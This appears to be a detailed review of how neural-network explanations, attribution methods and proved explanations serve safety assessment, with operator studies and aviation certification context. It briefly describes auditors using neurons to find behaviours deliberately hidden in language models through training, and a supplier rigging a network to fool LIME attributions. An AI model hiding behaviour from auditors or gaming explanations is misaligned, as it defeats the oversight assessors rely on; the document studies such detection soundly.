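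Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. According to their explanation, the network gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

With about 16.8 million possible inputs, a program can simply try them all, which gives the exact accuracy. A proof that uses the explanation needs far less computation, but guarantees less:

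| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of each part | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out small, apparently random contributions in each part of the network, and the proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle, because the worst case can grow from part to part even when the real effect is tiny. Interval arithmetic has the same problem in deep networks.

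*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method that, unlike extracted rules and concept probes, has a safeguard against wrong explanations. A verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case limit. The calculation is valid for any weights, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false.

Researchers have since extended the approach to other parts of a network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a ReLU layer helps to add numbers on a clock face, a step it says earlier studies had left unexplained, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how, in principle, a proof could start from a crosscoder, a second model trained to break a network's internal signals into simpler features. The paper uses the errors that arise where several features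 meet at the same neuron to measure how strongly those features interact.

None of this is ready for a safety case. The guarantees for the small transformers concern average accuracy over equally likely inputs, so even the 95.3% lower bound allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers. For a network of that size, an engineer would be better off testing every input. The approach would be worth the effort on networks too large for other methods, if someone could explain those networks well enough.

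### Whether single neurons are readable

Reading concepts out of a large network depends partly on whether its units have recognisable jobs, which researchers disputed in late 2026. Many had concluded that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, and had built separate models, such as crosscoders, to disentangle them. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata reports that in one open language model, counting positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

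*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the next month, tested written descriptions of neurons in another model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper acknowledges that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These triggers seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.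 They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, although most of those represent something related to it.

Readable neurons would not make a large network easy to review. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A reviewer who understood every neuron would still have to work out their combined effect, as with the hundreds of rules in an expert system.

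Neurons may be more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden through that training. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no labels.

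## What feature attributions and proved explanations show

Operators and assessors often want an explanation of a single output, such as the estimate for one landing. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each input a score for its contribution to the output.

### Scoring the braking network

The small braking network from the section on verifiers is simple enough to score by hand. Its inputs are speed v and wetness w, both between 0 and 1:

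f(v, w) = ReLU(v + w) − 1.5·ReLU(w − 0.5)

The estimate rises with wetness up to 0.5 and then falls, which is the fault the verifier found. For the fastest landing on the wettest runway, v and w are both 1 and the output is 1.25.

The gradient is the list of slopes at that point, 1 for speed and −0.5 for wetness. These slopes correctly predict the effect of small changes to this landing. At a wetness of 0.3, though, the wetness slope is 1, which does not reveal the fault. An input that matters can also have a slope of zero if its effect has levelled off.

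Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a reference input b, called the baseline, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

If the baseline is (0, 0), the slope for speed is 1 along the whole line, so speed scores 1. The slope for wetness is 1 over the first half and −0.5 over the second, so wetness scores 0.25. The scores add up to 1.25, the difference between the outputs at the two ends.

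Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players. The method gives the inputs their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each one causes:

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [val(S ∪ {i}) − val(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and n is the number of inputs. The term val(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the rest take reference values. The number of sets doubles with each added input, so the standard tool, SHAP, usually estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

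LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note in *When to Trust AI* that the method assumes the network is nearly linear in a small area around the input.

For the same landing, these methods give quite different scores:

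| Method | Speed | Wetness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0.5) | 1 | −0.25 |
| Shapley values, compared with (0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values, compared with the average over the whole domain | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| LIME, with copies close to the landing | 1 | −0.5 |
| LIME, with equally weighted copies from the whole domain | 1 | 0.25 |

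Every row is a correct calculation, but the sign of the wetness score depends on the method and on settings the engineer chooses. The second row is the most misleading, because an engineer would hope to see a positive score for wetness. A faultless network that calculates v + 0.25w would get the same two scores, so nobody could use them to tell the two networks apart.

### The impossibility theorem

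Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, which can be one input or a whole dataset.
- Linearity: if the network simply adds up a separate term for each input, each input's score depends only on its own term.

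Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. Suppose an engineer uses an input's score to decide between two possible behaviours of the network near the input's actual value, such as whether the output rises or falls as that input increases. The engineer's rule will be right for some share of the networks whose output rises and some share of those whose output falls. The theorem shows that in the worst case these two shares add up to no more than 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

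The proof uses a network whose output depends on only one input. By completeness, that input's score must equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f far from x changes that average but not the behaviour near x, so any score can occur with any local behaviour. The braking network is a small example. With the average over the whole domain as the baseline, wetness has a Shapley value of exactly zero at both w = 0.3125 and w = 0.875, but the estimate is rising with wetness at the first point and falling at the second.

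The theorem assumes first that the input can vary over an interval around its actual value, with part of the baseline outside that interval. Second, it assumes that the family of possible networks includes some that combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, which is why most attribution methods work correctly on them.

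The worst case over all possible networks may not describe the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and wine measurements, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and sampled 20 test cases. They measured each network's actual behavior by moving one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the output. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted both the direction in which the output moved and whether it was unusually sensitive to that input.

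SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a published analysis of clinical trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's result. The two zero scores for wetness show why that conclusion does not follow.

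### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

The sensitivity test helps to find spurious cues, which are features that a network uses but should ignore. For example, an X-ray classifier might recognise a hospital's watermark instead of the disease. An engineer who suspects the watermark doesn't need attributions to check, and can simply alter it and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of the network would detect a dependence on ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

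Attributions would be more valuable if they could reveal a spurious cue that nobody had thought of, such as a watermark. The image results are discouraging, because the scores hardly showed which pixels the output was sensitive to. They are not conclusive, because the experiment scored single pixels, while a person looking at an attribution map might notice a bright patch in the corner. Still, the absence of such a patch is poor evidence that the network doesn't rely on a spurious cue.

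### Maps that survive random weights

For images, tools usually display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the high-scoring pixels. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

In one test, researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the attribution map with the original after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "shoe", and trained a network to memorise them. This network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained one.

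Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through each ReLU. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained network.

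With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird remained visible in the map. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image's own shapes appear in the map. An analyst looking at it could easily miss that the network no longer worked.

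Later work changed some of these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradient unmodified produce different maps when the network's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On this task, guided backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients. When an image contains only one object, a map may highlight it whatever the weights are, because there is little else to highlight.

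Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and finds that the maps change greatly when the weights are random. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the check can't establish that. A method that fails the check is useless for finding faults in a network, but one that passes may still give misleading scores, as integrated gradients does for the braking network.

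### Explanations that someone has manipulated

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the assessor. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier studies showing that an attacker can manipulate saliency maps. The proof of the impossibility theorem comes close to giving a method, since someone who controls the network's behaviour away from the real data can change the attribution scores without changing the outputs on that data.

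Suppose a supplier's network estimates how long bearings will last and is biased towards one manufacturer. Its inputs also include altitude and air pressure, which always match on real flights. LIME alters them separately, so most of its altered records describe impossible flights. The supplier could design the network to ignore the manufacturer whenever altitude and pressure don't match. LIME would then give the manufacturer a score near zero, although the manufacturer affects the estimate for every real bearing.

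An assessor could expose this by changing only the manufacturer in real records and running the network again. Assessors would be unwise to accept a supplier's attributions as evidence without a direct test like this.

### The case for attributions

The main argument for attributions is that they take little computation and can suggest where to look. If the map for an X-ray highlights the watermark, the engineer can suspect that the network relies on it and test this by covering the watermark. If the map is misleading, the engineer loses only the time spent on the test.

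In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) describe a success of this sort in fluid mechanics. Researchers used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then trained a controller to act on those structures. This controller reduced drag more effectively than one trained to minimise drag directly. The evidence for this is the measured drag, which does not depend on whether the SHAP scores were right.

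Vinuesa and colleagues propose using explanations as evidence for certification, so that trust in a network rests on understanding it rather than on its performance. Assessors would compare the explanations with conservation laws and other established physics. They would also watch how the explanations change under unusual or extreme conditions, hoping to find failures before accuracy drops, and would treat inconsistent scores as a sign that the network is uncertain.

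The paper argues for this framework but doesn't test it, and the braking network is a difficult case for the framework's first part. Speed and wetness both lengthen a real stopping distance, and integrated gradients gives both a positive score, so the explanation agrees with physics even though the network breaks the rule. When the physics is precise enough to judge an explanation, an engineer can usually write that physics as a property and check the network against it directly. The other two parts could be useful as warnings, but someone would first have to measure how many failures they catch and how many false alarms they raise.

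Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation. Two uses of attributions seem safe at present. A gradient correctly describes how the output responds to a small enough change in one input, and any attribution method can suggest a test. An assessor should reject a safety argument that assumes a positive score means raising the input raises the output, or that a zero score means the input has no effect, because the scores do not establish either.

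### Explanations with a proof

An abductive explanation identifies a set of inputs whose values are enough to guarantee the decision. For an actual input x and a set S of its entries, the claim is

for all x′ in X: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S, then the decision for x′ is the same as for x

This guarantee has the same form as the properties described earlier, so a verifier can prove it. The set of all inputs always provides the guarantee, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a minimal set, from which no input can be removed without losing the guarantee.

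Suppose the braking network triggers a warning whenever its estimate exceeds 0.85. For the landing at (1, 1), a program can find a minimal set by trying to release one input at a time:

1. It fixes wetness at 1 and lets speed vary. The estimate ranges from 0.25 to 1.25, so the warning can disappear and speed has to stay in the set.
2. It fixes speed at 1 and lets wetness vary. The estimate ranges from 1 to 1.5, so the warning always appears and the program removes wetness.

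The proved explanation is that this landing's speed guarantees the warning, however wet the runway is. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives the procedure for finding such explanations for networks of any size, using one verifier query per input.

The order of the queries can change the answer. For example, an alarm might sound if sensor A trips, or if B and C both trip. If all three have tripped, a program that releases A first ends with the set {B, C}, while one that releases B first ends with {A}. Both sets are minimal, but only {A} is the smallest possible. Although A and B are each safe to release alone, the program cannot release them together, because the alarm would stop if both sensors reset.

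*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed with researchers at Airbus, that can release many inputs at once. It uses linear relaxation to put an upper limit on how far each input could push the network towards a different class. If the current class leads by 1.0 and three inputs could reduce that lead by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the program can safely release the first two together but not all three. It then calculates tighter limits and tries to release more.

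Bassan and colleagues save time another way, by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network with known error limits, so that any explanation they prove for the smaller network also holds for the original. They also found that faster methods that sample inputs or rank them by heuristics usually produced sets that did not guarantee the decision.

### Network sizes and explanation sizes

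*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports explanations for networks with between 20 and 230,000 ReLU units, the largest with 17.2 million parameters. Reaching that size required changing the definition of an explanation. Under the usual definition, an input stays in the explanation if the verifier runs out of time while checking it, even though the input may be irrelevant. The new definition lists such inputs separately as unknown and lets them vary in later queries, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the decision.

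For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, explanations from the largest network contained 457 pixels on average, or 58% of the image. The verifier found a decision-changing alteration for 207 of those pixels, and whether one exists for the other 249 was unknown. Each explanation took about 74 minutes, compared with four hours under the usual definition, which identified no such alterations. For small colour photographs, the time fell from seven hours to 1.8 hours. These averages come from only three images per dataset.

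FAME is faster, though on smaller problems. For a convolutional network that reads digits, its explanations averaged 114 pixels and took 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for the earlier tool VeriX+. For one of the two traffic-sign networks, FAME's explanations were larger than VeriX+'s (333 inputs compared with 313), although Boumazouza and colleagues say they are consistently smaller. The team also produced what it believes are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image classifier.

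A set of 457 pixels provides a valid guarantee but is hard to read as an explanation. The guarantee is also local, since the remaining pixels could change by no more than a quarter of their range in the digit experiments, and by only 5% with FAME.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that the verifier queries behind such explanations do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. It instead covers networks that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each input, much like the boosting machines in the ground-failure study. For these networks, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, and each query concerns one small component. This is another reason to choose a simple design where it is accurate enough.

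### The dispute over Shapley values

Abductive explanations also gave critics a standard for judging attribution scores. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call an input irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no minimal explanation, and they show that such an input can have the largest Shapley value.

Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs. It could describe a fault detector with a maintenance switch and three sensors, which reports a fault if the switch is off and exactly one sensor has tripped. If the switch is off and no sensor has tripped, the detector reports no fault. The three sensor readings guarantee this result whether the switch is on or off, and they form the only minimal explanation. Yet the switch has a Shapley value of 0.172, while each sensor has −0.120.

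The calculation averages over all 16 combinations of inputs. Three of them produce a report, all with the switch off, so fixing the switch at "off" doubles the chance of a report from 3/16 to 3/8. This increase is true of the detector in general, but it has no bearing on the output in this case.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62% of them, an irrelevant input scored higher than a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. Each function has 16 combinations, so the 62% figure makes the problem look more common than it is. Across all functions, they counted 105,184 such reversals in about 1.05 million combinations, or roughly one in ten. An irrelevant input had the largest score of all in about one combination in 600. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals occur for functions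 with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

The first paper concluded that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". Later papers in this line of work propose a fix. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the use of the average output as val(S), and *The Explanation Game* (2025) identifies that choice as the only cause. One replacement gives a set of inputs the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. In the fault-detector example, each sensor then scores 1/3 and the switch scores zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires in general that an input score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The new scores are at least as hard to compute as the old ones.

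The critics are right that a user cannot use ordinary Shapley values to rank what a particular decision depends on. Their stronger conclusion depends on how they define relevance. An engineer can still use the original formula to find correctly how each input value moved the output away from its average, though an assessor seldom needs to know this.

### From one decision to the whole domain

A proved explanation is much stronger evidence than an attribution score, but it still covers only one decision. The explanation for the landing at (1, 1) is correct, but it doesn't show that the network breaks the wetness rule. At a speed of 0.5, for example, the estimate is 0.95 at a wetness of 0.6, so the warning appears. When the wetness rises to 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.8 and the warning disappears.

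An explanation of the first of these two landings might not reveal the fault either. If both inputs can take any value in the domain, the only minimal explanation contains both speed and wetness, which does not show in which direction each one affects the warning. If each input can change by at most 0.15, as in the local explanations that current tools produce for images, the minimal explanation is speed alone. An operator who reads the proved statement that speed guarantees the warning could then wrongly conclude that wetness does not matter.

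To find the fault, the engineer has to use a verifier to check whether a wetter runway can ever remove a warning. This check compares pairs of landings across the whole domain, and explanations for individual landings cannot settle it unless together they cover every landing.

An explanation can still help the engineer write a global property. The explanation for (1, 1) suggests that high speed alone may always trigger the warning. The engineer can write this as a rule, "if v > 0.85, then f(v, w) > 0.85". A verifier can prove the rule for every wetness because the estimate is never lower than the speed. The rule covers every fast landing, but slower landings, including those with the fault, need other checks.

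## Whether explanations help operators catch errors

A safety case that relies on a person to supervise a network has to show that the person will reject the network's wrong outputs. Many studies of explanations instead measure whether people like an explanation, whether it makes them trust the system more, or how often they follow the system's advice. All of these can increase while people accept more wrong outputs, so only a higher rate of rejecting wrong outputs supports the safety case.

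*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of clinical studies, describes a comparison of three kinds of explanation as its most rigorous example. The 118 participants, who were not medical experts, reported their understanding, trust and satisfaction. An explanation that makes a wrong diagnosis sound convincing could score well on all three. Another trial, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, used only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who always agreed would have got a perfect score.

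### Fewer errors overall, but more failures accepted

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, separately measured how people responded to right and wrong AI advice. In one experiment, 48 Siemens factory workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area.

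| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, score only | 93.5% | 72.4% |
| Correct advice accepted, with heatmap | 98.6% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected, score only | 86.4% | 57.7% |
| Wrong advice rejected, with heatmap | 96.9% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps made both groups more accurate overall, but the radiologists accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Let p be the share of advice that is correct, a the share of correct advice that people accept, and m the share of wrong advice that they accept. In a yes-or-no task,

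combined error rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m

The reported accuracy figures imply that the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so p is 0.9:

score only: 0.9 × 0.276 + 0.1 × 0.423 = 0.291

with heatmap: 0.9 × 0.179 + 0.1 × 0.492 = 0.210

For every 1,000 X-rays, the heatmaps cut the total number of errors from 291 to 210, but the number of AI mistakes that the radiologists accepted rose from 42 to 49. The whole improvement came from the radiologists overruling correct advice less often. If accepting a wrong output does more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the heatmaps increase the total harm. That ratio is quite plausible for a braking estimate, where rejecting a correct figure might lead to a diversion and accepting a wrong one might lead to the aircraft running off the end of the runway.

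The drop from 57.7% to 50.8% may be partly chance, because each radiologist saw only five wrong predictions. The drop also did not lead to more missed lesions, since both groups found 90.4% of them. The heatmaps mainly reduced false alarms.

The factory result is the best evidence that an explanation can help people catch errors, although it too is based on just five wrong predictions. The workers had a picture of a faultless board next to the one they were inspecting, so a heatmap showed them where to compare the two. A radiologist has no such reference for a faint shadow on a lung. Having a reference probably explains much of the difference between the groups, though the experiments did not test this.

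For comparison, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly one time in ten. Here the person has to act when the advice is wrong. The factory workers failed to do so about 14% of the time without heatmaps and 3% with them, while the radiologists failed 42% of the time without heatmaps and 49% with them.

### A model with a systematic bias

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied a harder case in an experiment published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three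 with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw image explanations of the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations recovered 2.3 points (after rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even recovering 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

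In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Highlighting may show which area the model relied on without showing why relying on it was a mistake. Attribution maps can mislead even a specialist in neural networks, as the previous section described, so a busy clinician is unlikely to be able to use them reliably to find a bias.

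Explanations can also add little when the AI is helpful. The clinical review describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

### Air traffic controllers and vehicle operators

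People rely too much on automated advice in control rooms and hospitals. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports that participants who used an aid to detect conflicts between aircraft were more accurate than people working manually when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations with 11 experienced controllers and 10 students. A search algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft on conflicting paths. One display showed only the proposal, another added a heatmap of safe and dangerous routes, and a third presented the solution step by step with alternatives. All 11 experienced controllers preferred the display that showed only the proposal, mainly because it let them decide faster. They also worried that the heatmap could hide important information on the radar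 screen.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, report that heatmaps reduced mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made controllers more willing to use the tool. The number, ages and sexes of the participants match those in the earlier paper, so this appears to be a different analysis of the same experiment. The 2025 paper's conclusion conflicts with the experts' stated preference. Willingness to use a tool also does not show whether controllers would have rejected a dangerous proposal. A smaller experiment with 16 participants, *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories*, compared two ways of presenting the automation's reasoning and found no significant difference in how often people accepted its advice.

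There is some direct evidence that controllers can use an explanation to find a fault. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic on displays that showed which aircraft each program considered relevant. They noticed that Hawk was over-cautious about one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots, which they judged to be no real risk. But the controllers were observing and commenting aloud, and the study did not measure what share of faults they would catch while responsible for the traffic.

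A larger experiment did measure this, although with students. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, so a careful reader could see when it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect.

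Among the 64 students who saw no confidence ratings, this information raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91%, but rejection of wrong advice hardly changed, going from 72% to 73%. Their combined error rate fell from about 18% to 13.5%, and they decided faster and trusted the aid more. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more information made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

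Other experiments have had better results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, describes some where people accepted more correct proposals and also rejected more incorrect ones. The benefit may depend on how reliable people know the aid to be. In an earlier vehicle experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, the researchers told participants beforehand how reliable the aid would be. Extra information helped participants reject wrong advice from an unreliable aid but not from a reliable one, perhaps because they no longer checked the reliable aid closely. This complicates a safety case, because operators will expect a component that has passed a strict assessment to be right.

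### Time pressure and displays of uncertainty

Operators may not have time to read an explanation. The experienced controllers thought detailed explanations would suit planning better than live traffic, where studying one conflict could distract them from the rest of the sector. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 12 or 25 seconds for each decision. Extra information improved their decisions, but again mostly because they accepted correct advice more often.

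A confidence rating is much quicker to read. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, 67 of the students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these meant 90% and 60%. The ratings were accurate but brought no overall benefit. When the aid was wrong, students rejected its advice 74% of the time if it was somewhat confident and 64% if it was highly confident. They also rejected correct advice more often when the aid was only somewhat confident. The ratings made students more suspicious of the less confident advice and less suspicious of the highly confident advice, even when it was wrong.

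Tatasciore and colleagues describe a more favourable study, in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence rating were less likely to follow bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them did the opposite of what the aid advised whenever its confidence was low, even when the advice was correct.

### Explanations before the task

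An explanation given beforehand takes no time during the operation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested such an explanation with a simplified ship simulator. An aid advised 72 students which way to turn to avoid another ship, and was right in 28 of the 32 cases that required a turn. Before starting, the students learned that the aid considered safe distance, delay and the navigation rules, which favour turning right and passing behind.

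The participants followed the aid's advice more often than those in an earlier experiment and performed better. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the researchers had also changed the advice by adding the navigation rules to the aid's calculation. Following advice more often helps only if the aid is usually better than the person, as it was here. In a second experiment, showing confidence ratings during the task brought no benefit.

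Advance explanations can also help people judge when to hand over a task. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who first received an explanation of an AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and delegated tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit from explaining what the AI was bad at. This seems a more promising use of a briefing, because an operator who knows that a network performs badly in glare can watch for glare without interpreting a map for every image.

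The explanation has to be right, though. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which some received correct advice with incorrect explanations. These explanations made the person and the AI perform worse together, and people kept using the faulty reasoning after the AI's help ended. A controller who trains with a system that gives incorrect explanations could therefore become worse at working without it.

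### Pooled results and feedback

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In the comparison with AI advice alone, which covered 7,706 participants, adding explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores are normally distributed, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person without them about 52.5% of the time.

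The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, which was not significant, in studies with a low risk. Feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals (small changes to the input that would alter the output) did not differ significantly from one another. Haag measured overall accuracy, so the small benefit may come from people accepting more correct advice rather than catching more errors.

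Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, suggest that people need to find out when the AI was wrong. They re-analysed 74 studies, comparing how well a person and an AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got explanations and learned the right answers, it did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

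A lack of feedback plausibly explains some of the poor results, but this isn't established. Only ten of the studies gave feedback in any condition, and none randomly assigned who received it. The vehicle students received feedback after every mission and still caught hardly any more errors when they had the extra information. Feedback is also scarce in real operations, since a controller who rejects a proposal seldom learns what would have happened if they had accepted it. Simulator training could provide feedback if it includes realistic failures.

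### Testing the operator's part of a safety case

Developers cannot tell from general findings whether an explanation will help operators catch a particular system's errors, so they need to run a trial with their own operators, displays and time limits. They must deliberately include wrong outputs in the trial and report how many of these the operators reject with and without the explanation.

A trial needs to test operators on many different failures. If operators miss one failure in ten, they will still catch 29 independent failures in a row about 5% of the time. A trial therefore needs at least 29 such failures, all caught, to support a miss rate below one in ten with 95% confidence. Showing the same five failures to more people would reveal little about how people respond to other failures.

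The failures should also be rare, since a network in service might fail once in several thousand outputs. The advice was wrong in 2.5% of the factory images and a quarter of the vehicle missions. An operator who has just seen two wrong answers in ten minutes is likely to be more alert than one who has seen none for a month.

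## How aviation authorities assess learned components

Before a network can be used on a certified aircraft, its maker has to convince an aviation authority that the evidence is good enough. The authority is EASA in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Neither has finished its rules for learned components. Their well-tried rules for ordinary software depend on a link between requirements and code that a trained network does not have.

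### Why the usual software evidence does not fit

Developers of airborne software normally follow a standard known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They divide the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system and then for its software, and record which code carries out each one. A reviewer can use this record to trace requirements to code and code back to requirements. If code serves no requirement, the developers have to justify it or remove it. The amount of evidence required depends on what a failure could do, from level A, where it could destroy the aircraft, down to level E, where it would not affect safety.

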